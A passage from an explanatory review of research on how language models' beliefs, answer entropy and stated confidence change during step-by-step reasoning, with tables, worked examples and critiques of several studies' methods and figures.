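Settings with Martingale Scores further from zero also tended to have worse Brier scores. In step-by-step forecasting, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below the 0.25 a model would get by always answering 50%, and a score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score above 0.25. This pattern is expected if beliefs become more extreme without becoming more accurate. A model that is right 60% of the time has a Brier score of 0.24 if it is always 60% confident, but 0.33 if it is always 90% confident.

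He and colleagues describe this link as causal, but they compared different settings, and something else could have made both scores worse. They adjusted for the domain, model, instructions and reasoning method, which rules out only some of the other explanations. They acknowledge that they did not show the link for paper decisions. The belief changes were predictable, but on average they moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth.

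### Other explanations for a positive slope

He and colleagues measured beliefs from the text of the trace, not from the reasoning model's token probabilities, which they consider an unreliable guide to belief. They asked the judge for its own view as an "independent third-party observer", and the starting belief is the judge's view before it reads any reasoning. The slope may therefore partly reflect how GPT-4o responds to arguments. For example, if a model is 80% sure of an answer throughout its trace, a judge that starts at 60% and finds the argument convincing could still record a rise to 80%.

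Three other language models gave ratings that correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.75 to 0.78. Two people rated about 20 problems each, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.72. The ratings are therefore not arbitrary, but confident writing could still sway different judges in the same way.

The judge also received the whole trace at once and was told to rate each step using only that step and the ones before it. If later text influenced the early ratings, the slope could be positive even for a perfect Bayesian. Suppose the correct starting belief is 0.5 for each of two questions, and reasoning moves one belief to 0.8 and the other to 0.2. A judge influenced by the endings might rate the starting beliefs as 0.55 and 0.45, so that the higher one rises and the lower one falls. Showing the judge one step at a time would prevent this.

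Beliefs should also become more extreme if they start out underconfident. If 80% of the claims that a model rates at 60% are true, reasoning that raises its confidence in them to 80% improves its calibration and produces a positive slope. Underconfidence is unlikely to explain the forecasting results, because higher scores went with worse Brier scores. It could still explain the ChangeMyView results, since there is no answer key to check them against.

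Random error in the ratings is not a good explanation for positive slopes, because it usually pushes the slope down. If a rating is too high by chance, the next one will probably be lower, and if it is too low, the next will probably be higher. Akke and colleagues calculate that this gives a rational agent an average slope of

−σ² / (V + σ²)

where V is the variance of the true beliefs and σ² is the variance of the error. If the true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the errors 0.05, the slope is about −0.06. So if the errors at successive steps are independent, the true slopes in He and colleagues' study are higher than the reported ones.

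A slope of zero doesn't guarantee that belief changes are unpredictable, either. If every belief rose by 0.1, the changes would be perfectly predictable, but the slope would be zero and only the intercept, β₀, would show the increase.

*From Drift to Coherence* checks for that kind of drift using exact token probabilities. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B answered a common-sense question many times in a row, writing one letter per line with no reasoning in between. The average probability of each option across repeated runs drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled, whereas for a martingale it would have stayed level throughout. The drift mostly disappeared when the researchers first gave the model five answers it had produced independently.

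*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter forecasting model on 302 questions with short written answers. It compared the token probabilities of the model's answers after an empty reasoning section with those after the model's own reasoning. The leading answer's probability was higher after reasoning on 67% of questions. This result is compatible with a martingale, in which the probability of whichever answer is currently favoured also tends to rise.

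When the model's immediate answer was wrong, the model reached the correct answer after reasoning only 4% of the time and kept the same wrong answer 72% of the time. The correct answer was usually not among those the model had considered likely, so the model may have lacked the knowledge it needed. Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points.

### How an initial leaning affects the trace and the answer

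A model's initial leaning could affect its final answer by influencing what the model writes in its trace or how it uses the trace when it answers. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* separates these two effects in Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B. The researchers measured each model's leaning from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice options without reasoning, and treated low answer entropy as a strong leaning. They then had four stronger models judge which answer each trace supported, and took the majority view.

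When Mistral-7B leaned strongly toward one answer to a common-sense question, its reasoning traces were shorter and more likely to support its initial answer. They also contained fewer reasons for rejecting the alternatives. This could be bias, but it could also mean the question was easy and needed little argument.

The questions the model was confidently wrong about are better evidence. The more it favoured a wrong answer at the start, the less accurate its final answers were, while its ability to follow its own trace changed much less. Most of the additional errors therefore came from what it wrote in the trace rather than from how it used the trace.

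To isolate the second effect, the researchers gave OLMo2-7B traces written by Mistral-7B, and vice versa. They chose traces that contained enough information to answer the question but supported a different answer from the one the model reading them initially favoured. The table shows how often that model followed the trace.

| Reader and questions | Strong leaning | Medium leaning | Weak leaning |
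|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B, CommonsenseQA | 50% | 64% | 78% |
| Mistral-7B, CommonsenseQA | 51% | 72% | 83% |
| OLMo2-7B, SocialIQA | 42% | 43% | 57% |
| Mistral-7B, SocialIQA | 38% | 57% | 70% |

When the readers had a strong leaning, they rejected the trace about half the time or more. This complicates the self-persuasion account, because text in a model's context did not automatically persuade it. Rejecting a trace might also have been correct, since the table measures agreement with the trace, not accuracy.

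The researchers also tested whether reasoning helps more when a model has less to recall from memory, since a leaning toward one answer could affect which facts it recalls. They used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, with and without those facts in the prompt. When the facts were supplied, reasoning raised accuracy by 7.4 percentage points instead of 3.5 for Mistral-7B, and by 5.7 instead of 2.6 for Llama3-8B. For OLMo2-7B, the gain fell from 3.5 to 2.6 points, so the evidence is mixed even among these three small models.

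### Reasoning alone and learning from new data

When a model reasons without new data, its initial leaning can affect which arguments it writes down and therefore what it uses as evidence, whereas the result of an experiment does not depend on that leaning.

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70, and each piece of outside evidence has a two-in-three chance of favouring the correct answer. A Bayesian would double the odds of "yes" after favourable evidence and halve them after unfavourable evidence. The chance that the next piece favours "yes" is 0.7 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 1/3, or about 0.57. The table compares the Bayesian with two models that update incorrectly. The first writes its own arguments, makes 70% of them favour "yes" to match its leaning, and treats them as outside evidence. The second receives outside evidence but multiplies or divides the odds by four instead of two.

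| | Chance that the next item favours "yes" | Belief if it does | Belief if it does not | Average belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evidence, weighed correctly | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Own arguments, treated as evidence | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Outside evidence, weighed too heavily | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.67 |

A model that starts at 0.30 changes by the same amounts in the opposite direction. The slope between the two starting points is about +0.19 for the self-written arguments and −0.14 for the overweighted evidence. The same model could therefore entrench its beliefs when it reasons alone and overreact when it receives new data.

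Akke and colleagues found overreaction in GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. In each of ten rounds, the model chose a batch of experiments, such as combinations of solvent, temperature and other conditions for a chemical reaction, and then received the measured results. A judge, GPT-5-mini, read each trace and estimated how likely the model thought each option was to be part of the best combination.

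The researchers corrected the slope for random error by using the belief from one round earlier, whose error is unrelated to the errors in the latest change. They checked this on a simulated Bayesian with noisy ratings, whose slope was −0.035 without the correction and 0.002 with it.

After correction, the language models' slopes were still negative in every round, and their beliefs moved more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Beliefs changed about three times as much after the first results as in later rounds. The pattern was similar when the researchers replaced the chemical names with generic labels, and when they removed all mention of chemistry, so it did not depend on the models' knowledge of the subject.

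The judge's estimates were overconfident, and Akke and colleagues couldn't tell whether the judge or the models caused this. If the judge exaggerated the models' leanings, ordinary changes of mind would look like overreaction. The researchers got the same result when they inferred beliefs from the experiments the models chose. But a model may try a different solvent to learn more about it, without having lost confidence in the first.

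Akke and colleagues consider their findings complementary to those of He and colleagues. Outside data could plausibly explain the opposite slopes, but the studies also used different models and tasks. Running the same models on the same questions, with and without new data, would test this more directly.

Other studies give conflicting results on whether models overreact to outside evidence. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) reports that models consistently give past evidence too little weight, which fits with overreaction to recent data. But *DERELAB* (2026), which tests whether models revise conclusions when new facts arrive, reports significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type.

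Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, gave models intensive-care records along with an earlier estimate of the patient's risk. Raising the earlier estimate from 10% to 90%, with the current evidence held fixed, increased the models' own estimates by 26.2 percentage points. Some increase is reasonable, since Bayes' rule takes prior probabilities into account. But when an earlier estimate changed a model's prediction, the prediction got worse more often than it improved.

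A model can also bias the outside evidence it gathers by choosing what to look for. In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), eleven models proposed tests to discover a hidden rule and favoured, to varying degrees, tests that fit their current guess. Recent models with longer reasoning traces showed less of this bias and solved more of the problems.

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) studies how models answer questions from supplied documents. It reports that paraphrases of one document were often nearly as persuasive as separate documents. If models respond to their own writing in the same way, restating a point in a reasoning trace could raise their confidence without adding evidence. The study also found that beliefs before and after step-by-step reasoning were highly correlated, and suggests that reasoning often rationalizes the initial belief. But rational beliefs would also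 be correlated, since new evidence usually changes a belief only partly.

### Counting letters

*Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, 2026) tested how models combine evidence on a task with an exact rule. The models saw one letter per conversation turn and then had to say which of two letters had appeared more often. In the standard version, the two letters appeared 22 and 18 times. Every appearance should count equally, so the researchers used regression to estimate how much a letter at each position affected the final preference.

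The researchers compared seven models' direct answers with their answers after reasoning. The direct answers depended mostly on the last few letters and were little or no better than guessing. After reasoning, the letters had nearly equal weight, and the models gave the correct answer a higher probability. In the traces the researchers inspected, the models went back through the letters, wrote down counts, and used those counts to answer.

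Here, reasoning gave the models good grounds for greater confidence even though they saw no new letters. When they answered directly, they weighted recent letters heavily, which resembles the overreaction in the biochemistry experiments, but the models in those experiments overreacted even while reasoning. A model can count letters by following a simple procedure in its trace, but weighing a few experimental results against prior knowledge is harder to reduce to such a procedure.

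Xue and colleagues also had the models play ten shorter games in one conversation. The models answered without reasoning and found out after each game whether they were right. Over the ten games, this experience made them more confident but less accurate, as their response probabilities became more concentrated while the probability of the correct answer fell. The last letter also gained even more influence.

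## Falling uncertainty and correct answers in sixteen models

A model can become surer of its answer while the correct answer becomes less likely, as in the letter-counting games. In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez I Català, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2026) asked when a fall in answer entropy means that the correct answer is becoming more likely. Their first version, in April, covered eleven models and three benchmarks, and by October they had expanded it to sixteen models and four benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH, SVAMP (more arithmetic word problems) and ARC (multiple-choice science questions).

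### The assumption

Answer entropy is the same whether the leading answer is right or wrong, so a fall in it says nothing about correctness by itself. The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption supplies the missing link. It holds if reasoning steps that lower answer entropy also make the correct answer more probable on average. Let δ be the fall in entropy at a step, and let Δ be the change in the logarithm of the correct answer's probability. The assumption is then

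E[Δ | δ > 0] > 0

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove that this can fail, using a model that gives the correct answer and one wrong answer 50% each. Its next step is equally likely to take the correct answer to 90% or to 10%. Entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits either way, but half the time the correct answer loses most of its probability. The average change in the logarithm is

½ log₂(0.9/0.5) + ½ log₂(0.1/0.5) = −0.74 bits

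The correct answer's average probability is still 50%, as the martingale property requires. The result is negative because the logarithm falls more when the probability drops to 10% than it rises when the probability increases to 90%.

For the same reason, if researchers measure probabilities by resampling, the logarithm can never rise on average over all the steps a model might write next. The assumption can hold only because it leaves out the steps that raise entropy, and whether it holds can depend on whether the model already leans towards the correct answer. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 80%, and the next step takes it to 90% two times in three and to 60% otherwise. Only the move to 90% lowers entropy, so the assumption holds. If a wrong answer starts at 80% instead and behaves in the same way, the only step that lowers entropy takes the correct answer from 20% to 10%,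 so the assumption fails.

### Why training might make it hold

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove that if the reasoning in the training data carries information about the answers that follow it, a model that imitates the data closely enough will write reasoning that carries information about its own answers. They argue that those answers may still be wrong, because most of the text in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, does not consistently pair reasoning with correct answers. Worked solutions and rewards for correct results do, so the researchers expect the link between reasoning and correct answers to strengthen in post-training, the later stages that turn a "base" model into one that follows instructions or reasons at length.

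They also derive a limit on accuracy from Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. If H is the true uncertainty about the correct answer, in bits, and there are n possible answers, then

error rate ≥ (H − 1) / log₂(n − 1)

With nine possible answers and 2 bits of entropy, at least a third of answers must be wrong, provided the model's entropy matches the true uncertainty. Below 1 bit, the formula no longer guarantees any mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee correct answers either.

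### The alignment coefficient

To compare models, the researchers calculate an alignment coefficient for each trace. This is the correlation, across points in the trace, between answer entropy and the surprisal of the correct answer. Surprisal is −log₂ p, where p is the answer's probability, so it is zero at 100%, 1 bit at 50% and 3.3 bits at 10%. A positive coefficient means the correct answer tends to gain probability as entropy falls, and a negative one means the correct answer tends to lose probability.

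They estimate both quantities by resampling 16 continuations at regular intervals along the trace. In these two invented traces, every continuation gives either the correct answer or the same wrong one.

| | Start | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer entropy in both traces, in bits | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Trace A: correct continuations out of 16 | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| Trace A: surprisal of the correct answer, in bits | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
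| Trace B: correct continuations out of 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Trace B: surprisal of the correct answer, in bits | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

The coefficient is 0.94 for trace A and almost exactly −1 for trace B, although their entropies are identical.

With only two possible answers, the coefficient is positive if the correct answer's probability stays above 50% and negative if it stays below. This connection is looser when there are more possible answers, but a model that is usually right will still tend to have a higher coefficient than one that is usually wrong. A rise in the coefficient after post-training may therefore partly reflect a rise in accuracy.

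### Base models and their tuned versions

The table compares average coefficients on GSM8K for five base models and their instruction-tuned versions.

| | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.530 | 0.522 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.297 | 0.641 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | −0.361 | 0.576 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | −0.315 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.682 | 0.744 |

Tuning turned the coefficient from negative to positive in all four Gemma and LLaMA models. The Qwen base model's coefficient was already strongly positive, so post-training can't be the only source of the alignment. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data contained more reasoning, an explanation that fits their broader view that the data matters but that they did not test. On SVAMP, the base version of LLaMA-3.2-3B scored slightly higher than the tuned one, 0.424 against 0.399.

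Some kinds of tuning worked better than others. DeepSeek-Chat-7B had coefficients of only 0.143 to 0.346 on GSM8K, SVAMP and ARC, possibly because its training emphasized helpful conversation. The first version of the paper also included Olmo-3-7B-Think before and after reinforcement learning. Its coefficient on GSM8K fell from 0.964 to 0.885, and it fell on the other two benchmarks as well. Rewards for correct results therefore did not increase the alignment in that model, although it was already so high that it had little room to rise.

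A fine-tuning experiment gives better evidence of cause because it follows a single model. The researchers trained the Gemma-2-2B base model on GSM8K's worked solutions and measured the coefficient on separate test questions every 25 training steps. It began negative, rose steadily and stayed positive. The worked solutions may have raised the coefficient by teaching the model to reason towards correct answers, but they also taught it to write its answer in a fixed format and then stop. The format could matter because the researchers recorded every continuation without a readable answer as "null" and counted null as an answer. If a base model often fails to state an answer clearly, its entropy partly measures how consistently it fails. Recalculating the coefficient without the null answers would help separate these effects.

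The researchers tested several other explanations on 100 GSM8K questions. Shuffling the tokens of the partial traces brought the coefficient close to zero in most of the four models tested. For the tuned Qwen2.5-3B, it fell from 0.744 to −0.005. Text length alone therefore does not produce the alignment, though the coefficient may also have fallen because the models could not continue scrambled text sensibly. Changing the sampling randomness moved the tuned Gemma-2-2B's coefficient between 0.385 and 0.616, so small differences between models mean little. Qwen's gain from tuning is small compared with this variation, but the tuned version scored higher at all six settings.

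Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the assumption directly, because it concerns how reasoning relates to correct answers in the distribution that training produces, which they cannot observe. The coefficient can only show whether a model behaves as expected if the assumption holds. The models they studied are also small, with 1.5 to 34 billion parameters, and mostly date from 2024.

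### The distilled model on MATH

The most striking reversal is in the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose coefficient was 0.795 on GSM8K but −0.775 on MATH. Taken at face value, this means that on the harder problems the model became more confident as it moved away from the correct answer. According to the researchers, the alignment can break down when a task exceeds a model's abilities.

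The researchers' limit of 600 tokens per response may also have contributed, since distilled reasoning models often write far more. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), which measured similar trajectories, reports that about 60% of this model's traces ran past 600 tokens on a sample of 50 MATH-500 problems. Even with 4,096 tokens, 22% were unfinished.

Unfinished answers can make the coefficient negative even when the model gives no wrong answers. Suppose that early in a trace, 8 of the 16 continuations reach the correct answer and 8 run out of tokens, and that later all 16 run out. Every answer is then null, so entropy falls from 1 bit to zero as the correct answer disappears. The −0.775 is therefore weak evidence that the model was growing more confident in wrong answers. Repeating the measurement with a much higher token limit would show how much of the effect remains.

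### Alignment and calibration

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about post-training in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They tested base and instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, on four sets of questions. They sampled several responses to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated in any format.

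Their explanation is that next-token training corrects errors that are easy to correct. If a base model gives 70% of its probability to answers meaning "Paris" on questions where it is right only 60% of the time, it could predict text better by making those answers less likely. To do this, it must be able to predict how likely it is to answer "Paris" before it starts writing. Before working through a problem, a model usually can't predict which answer it will reach.

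The two sets of results are compatible because the alignment coefficient measures whether the correct answer gains probability as entropy falls, not whether the model's final confidence matches its accuracy. A tuned model might go from 70% to 99% confidence on questions it gets right 80% of the time. The correct answer would gain probability on most of those questions, giving a high average coefficient, but the model would end up 19 points overconfident.

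### Steady falls and large falls

The alignment coefficient requires an answer key, so users can't rely on it to decide whether to trust a new answer. A study from March 2026 tested whether they could use the shape of the entropy trajectory instead, which requires no answer key. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 300 GSM8K problems step by step. After each step, the study sampled five continuations from the model and estimated the entropy of their answers.

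Entropy never rose in 221 of the traces. Of these, 68.8% ended in a correct answer, compared with 46.8% of the rest, so the odds of being correct were 2.5 times as high. The size of the total fall did not predict correctness (correlation −0.06). One likely reason is that the total depends on the starting entropy. For example, a fall from 2 bits to 1 is larger than a fall from 0.3 bits to zero, but it leaves the model much less certain.

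Answering only the questions on which uncertainty fell steadily raised accuracy from 63.0% to 68.8% but left a quarter of all questions unanswered. A simpler method reached 70.6% with about 830 tokens per question instead of 1,500. It took the majority answer from three complete traces and answered the same share of questions, choosing those where the traces agreed most.

The 300-problem results may not be typical. The same model correctly answered about 90% of the full GSM8K test set and 63% of the sample, which suggests a problem with the sample or its scoring. The gap between steady and unsteady traces was 11.5 percentage points on the full set, compared with 21.9 in the sample. It was 33.3 points on MATH-500, and 34.7 points for Mistral-7B-Instruct on 300 GSM8K problems.

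*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* reports an independent reproduction on four models and the complete GSM8K and MATH-500 test sets, with hypotheses and analyses fixed in advance. For the original Qwen model, traces with a steady fall were again more accurate, by 9.6 points on GSM8K and 27.5 on MATH-500. The total fall again did not predict correctness on GSM8K (−0.018), but it predicted it well on MATH-500 (0.414). This table gives the AUROC of four signals for three of the models.

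| | Entropy never rises | Number of rises | Final entropy | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 0.591 | 0.620 | 0.606 | 0.486 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 0.569 | 0.690 | 0.771 | 0.738 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.667 | 0.700 | 0.728 | 0.589 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 0.568 | 0.675 | 0.774 | 0.730 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 0.514 | 0.562 | 0.812 | 0.779 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 0.502 | 0.599 | 0.786 | 0.758 |

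Final entropy was the best signal in every row except Qwen on GSM8K, so the model's certainty at the end usually mattered more than whether its uncertainty fell steadily. The two are hard to separate with only five continuations per step, because random variation alone will produce apparent rises in entropy whenever a model is undecided. Among traces with at least one rise, the size of the largest rise added little.

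The comparison somewhat favours final entropy, because the last five continuations supplied both that entropy and the graded answer. On 100 MATH-500 problems, grading the trace's own answer instead lowered the AUROC of final entropy from 0.772 to 0.698, still above the 0.660 for the number of rises.

In the distilled model, entropy fell steadily in only 17 of 1,319 GSM8K traces and 3 of 500 MATH-500 traces, too few to be useful. Its traces had more steps, and so more chances for a rise, and the 600-token limit cut many of them short. For Qwen on MATH-500, raising the limit to 1,280 tokens reduced the share of unfinished traces from 36% to 3%, and the total fall in entropy still predicted correctness at least as well as before, so the limit does not explain that result.

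On MATH-500, 26% of the Qwen traces in which uncertainty fell steadily still ended in a wrong answer, as did about half of such Llama traces. According to the reproduction, a model trained to lower its answer entropy smoothly could also pass this test without becoming more reliable. This is a concern for methods such as *ERR+* (2026), which bases a training reward on drops in next-token entropy.

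## Confidence stated in words

A model can state its confidence in a single reply, whereas estimating answer entropy takes many continuations. In large reasoning models, this stated confidence tends to predict correctness better as the reasoning continues. A study of a smaller model reports that some reasoning makes calibration worse, although its figures partly contradict this.

### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

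*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim et al., NeurIPS 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families, all with about 32 billion parameters. One pair was the same model, Qwen3-32B, with its thinking mode on and off. The ordinary models also reasoned step by step, but more briefly and directly. Every model had to answer the question, assess its confidence, and pick one of ten levels from "almost no chance" (0 to 10%) to "almost certain" (90 to 100%).

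The researchers took 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA contain factual questions. The other four datasets are the math and non-math parts of MMLU-Pro and of SuperGPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice benchmark. They report that the reasoning model had a better calibration error, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

The true count may be slightly lower. In the full results, the Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 has a worse calibration error than its counterpart on MMLU-Pro math (0.105 against 0.094), a fourth exception. The main results for QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B's thinking mode are also identical to three decimal places on every dataset, which looks like a copying error. The reasoning models still do better in most of the remaining comparisons.

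The factual questions give the clearest evidence because reasoning models were not consistently more accurate on them. On NonambigQA, GLM-Z1 was 7 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary GLM-4, yet it had a lower calibration error (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643). The reasoning models were still overconfident. The distilled Qwen model rarely gave a confidence below 55% but got only 49% of NonambigQA questions right.

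### How calibration changes along the trace

Yoon and colleagues then cut the reasoning traces from the factual questions at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of their length, and forced the models to give an answer and a confidence level at each point. Most reasoning models became steadily better calibrated as the traces got longer, though the trend in Qwen3's calibration error was not statistically significant. The non-reasoning models showed no consistent improvement, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before any reasoning.

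In one trace, the model's confidence changed while its answer stayed the same. The question was who set up the council of 500 in Athens, and the distilled Qwen model correctly answered "Cleisthenes" at every cut. Its confidence rose when it wrote that Cleisthenes had created the council, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected him.

To find out which parts of a trace matter, the researchers removed some and had the same model answer again. They used GPT-4.1 to make two edited versions. One left out hedges, such as "I think" and "maybe", and the other left out everything that did not directly support the final answer, including alternatives and backtracking. Both versions also lacked the passage in which the model assessed its own confidence.

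| Text given to the model | TriviaQA, calibration error | TriviaQA, AUROC | NonambigQA, calibration error | NonambigQA, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No reasoning | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

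With a one-sided trace, from which the alternatives had been cut, the model's calibration error was about as high as with no reasoning. Yoon and colleagues conclude that exploring and revising matter most. However, cutting the alternatives also cuts hedges. In their example, about which country awards the Order of the Elephant, the one-sided version has no hedges left. Removing only the hedges raised calibration error about half as much as using the one-sided trace on both datasets, so the wording may account for a good part of the effect.

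The researchers also induced this style of reasoning in three ordinary models by putting three of the distilled model's traces into their prompts. Calibration improved in all of them. GLM-4's calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029. This overstates the improvement a little, because the baseline used separate turns for the answer and the confidence, which worked badly for GLM-4. With a single prompt, its baseline error was 0.084, still well above 0.029.

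When the researchers added "Wait" to make a reasoning model continue after it had finished, its calibration did not reliably improve.

### Starting from no reasoning

In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) studied the same distilled Qwen model, which they call DeepSeek R1-32B, but allowed it no reasoning at first and then gradually more. They used 270 open-ended questions on facts and mathematics. They added "Wait" when the model tried to stop early and made it answer when it reached the limit.

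Without reasoning, stated confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.56. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.80 and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. The highest AUROC was 0.88. Average confidence in right answers stayed at about 95%, while confidence in wrong answers fell to about 80%.

That fall in stated confidence contrasts with what Fu and colleagues found on MMLU, where reasoning raised the token probabilities of wrong answers. Both results can be true. When a model considers three candidates and settles on one, its next words become easy to predict, but the two rejected candidates are also reasons for doubt, which a stated percentage can reflect. The studies used different models and questions, so a better test would measure both kinds of confidence on the same traces.

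Longer reasoning did not make the model more accurate on factual questions, but the model's stated confidence still became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84 with about 220 tokens of reasoning. This improvement therefore does not depend on the model correcting its easier mistakes and leaving a different set of wrong answers.

Podolak and Verma argue that the model has no internal estimate of its confidence to report, so it has to write out the alternatives first. To test this, they gave the model's reasoning traces to GPT-4o-mini and had it predict the model's final answer from a list of candidates. With traces of about 3,400 tokens, the uncertainty of GPT-4o-mini's predictions identified wrong answers about as well as the model's own stated confidence (AUROC 0.841 against 0.851).

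This shows that the text contains useful information about confidence, but the model may have other sources too. The two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so they often differed on which questions were doubtful. The list of candidates also always included the correct answer, so GPT-4o-mini's own knowledge could have affected its predictions.

Another of their results is evidence against this. They sampled ten short answers to each question without reasoning, grouped them by meaning and calculated the entropy, which gave an AUROC of 0.88. The model's predictions therefore already contained much information about its likely mistakes, but the confidence it stated without reasoning did not reflect it. Having to answer immediately may also have been a problem, as it probably was in Lewis-Lim and colleagues' tests of distilled models.

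### The calibration drift experiment

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (June 2026) argues that more reasoning can raise a model's confidence more than its accuracy. The paper used 47 trick questions, such as whether "all A are B" and "all B are C" imply that "all C are A". Llama-3.1-8B answered them under four instructions: to answer directly, to write two or three sentences first, to solve the problem step by step, or to try several approaches and check its work. It then stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 1 in response to a follow-up prompt. The paper tested the larger Llama-3.3-70B only without reasoning, so its results cannot show how reasoning affects that model.

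The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model. Average confidence is the paper's accuracy figure plus its figure for the gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Reasoning | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap, in points | Reported calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 | 0.044 |
| Light | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 | 0.050 |
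| Heavy | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 | 0.015 |

The calibration errors in the last column are highest with light reasoning and lowest with heavy reasoning, but they are too small to be correct. Expected calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, because overconfidence in one group of answers can cancel underconfidence in another when calculating the gap, but not when calculating the error. With heavy reasoning, the error must be at least 0.245, not 0.015, unless the paper calculated the error and the gap from different responses.

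The model was most overconfident without reasoning, as measured by the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy. Heavy reasoning halved that gap, raising accuracy by 28 points and confidence by 3. The gap was larger with medium reasoning than with light reasoning, but each setting had only about 40 to 50 usable responses. Across both models, only 574 of 1,368 responses were usable, and a model may have been more likely to hedge instead of giving a number when it was unsure.

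### The proof that confidence inflates

The paper also offers a proof, which makes the self-persuasion account more precise. Its "commitment model" assumes that the language model first picks a hypothesis, h₀, and that everything it writes afterwards depends on h₀. Let C be the share of reasoning tokens that support h₀. The argument has three steps:

1. As the trace grows, each new token is at least as likely to support h₀ as the one before, so the expected value of C never falls.
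2. Stated confidence never decreases as C increases, so expected confidence never falls either.
3. The answer is correct only if h₀ was correct, so further reasoning cannot improve accuracy.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that the model never revises its first hypothesis. If that were true, and the model picked its first hypothesis the same way under every instruction, accuracy would not change with the amount of reasoning, but in the experiment it rose from 46% to 74%. The paper acknowledges that real models revise their hypotheses, especially when they reason at length.

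The second step also needs further assumptions, because a model's average stated confidence can fall while the average of C rises. Suppose C is 0.6 in every trace and then becomes either 0.5 or 0.8 with equal probability, which raises its average to 0.65. If the model states 90% confidence whenever C is at least 0.6 and 50% otherwise, its average stated confidence falls from 90% to 70%. This could not happen if, for example, stated confidence rose in a straight line with C.

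The commitment model may still be a fair description of one-sided reasoning. When Yoon and colleagues removed the alternatives from a trace, the remaining text mostly supported one hypothesis, and the language model became overconfident. Traces that examine other answers do not fit the commitment model's central assumption.

### Reconciling the results

Much of the conflict disappears if we set aside the impossible calibration errors, but Llama-3.1-8B still gave 98% confidence to answers that were right only about 70% of the time. Its small size and lack of special training to reason could explain this, since Yoon and colleagues found that the calibration advantage of reasoning models grew with size. The type of question could also matter. Trick questions suggest a particular wrong answer, and a model that writes only two or three sentences of reasoning may justify that answer instead of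 testing it. On the "all C are A" question, Llama-3.1-8B gave the same wrong answer with complete confidence both without reasoning and with light reasoning.

How researchers ask for confidence also affects measured calibration. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a plain number instead of one of ten levels, the distilled Qwen reasoning model's calibration error on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.184, almost as high as its ordinary counterpart's 0.195. On NonambigQA, the reasoning model was slightly worse than its counterpart (0.380 against 0.374). Giving both kinds of model the trick questions with the ten-level scale would help separate these explanations.

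### Proposing the same answer repeatedly

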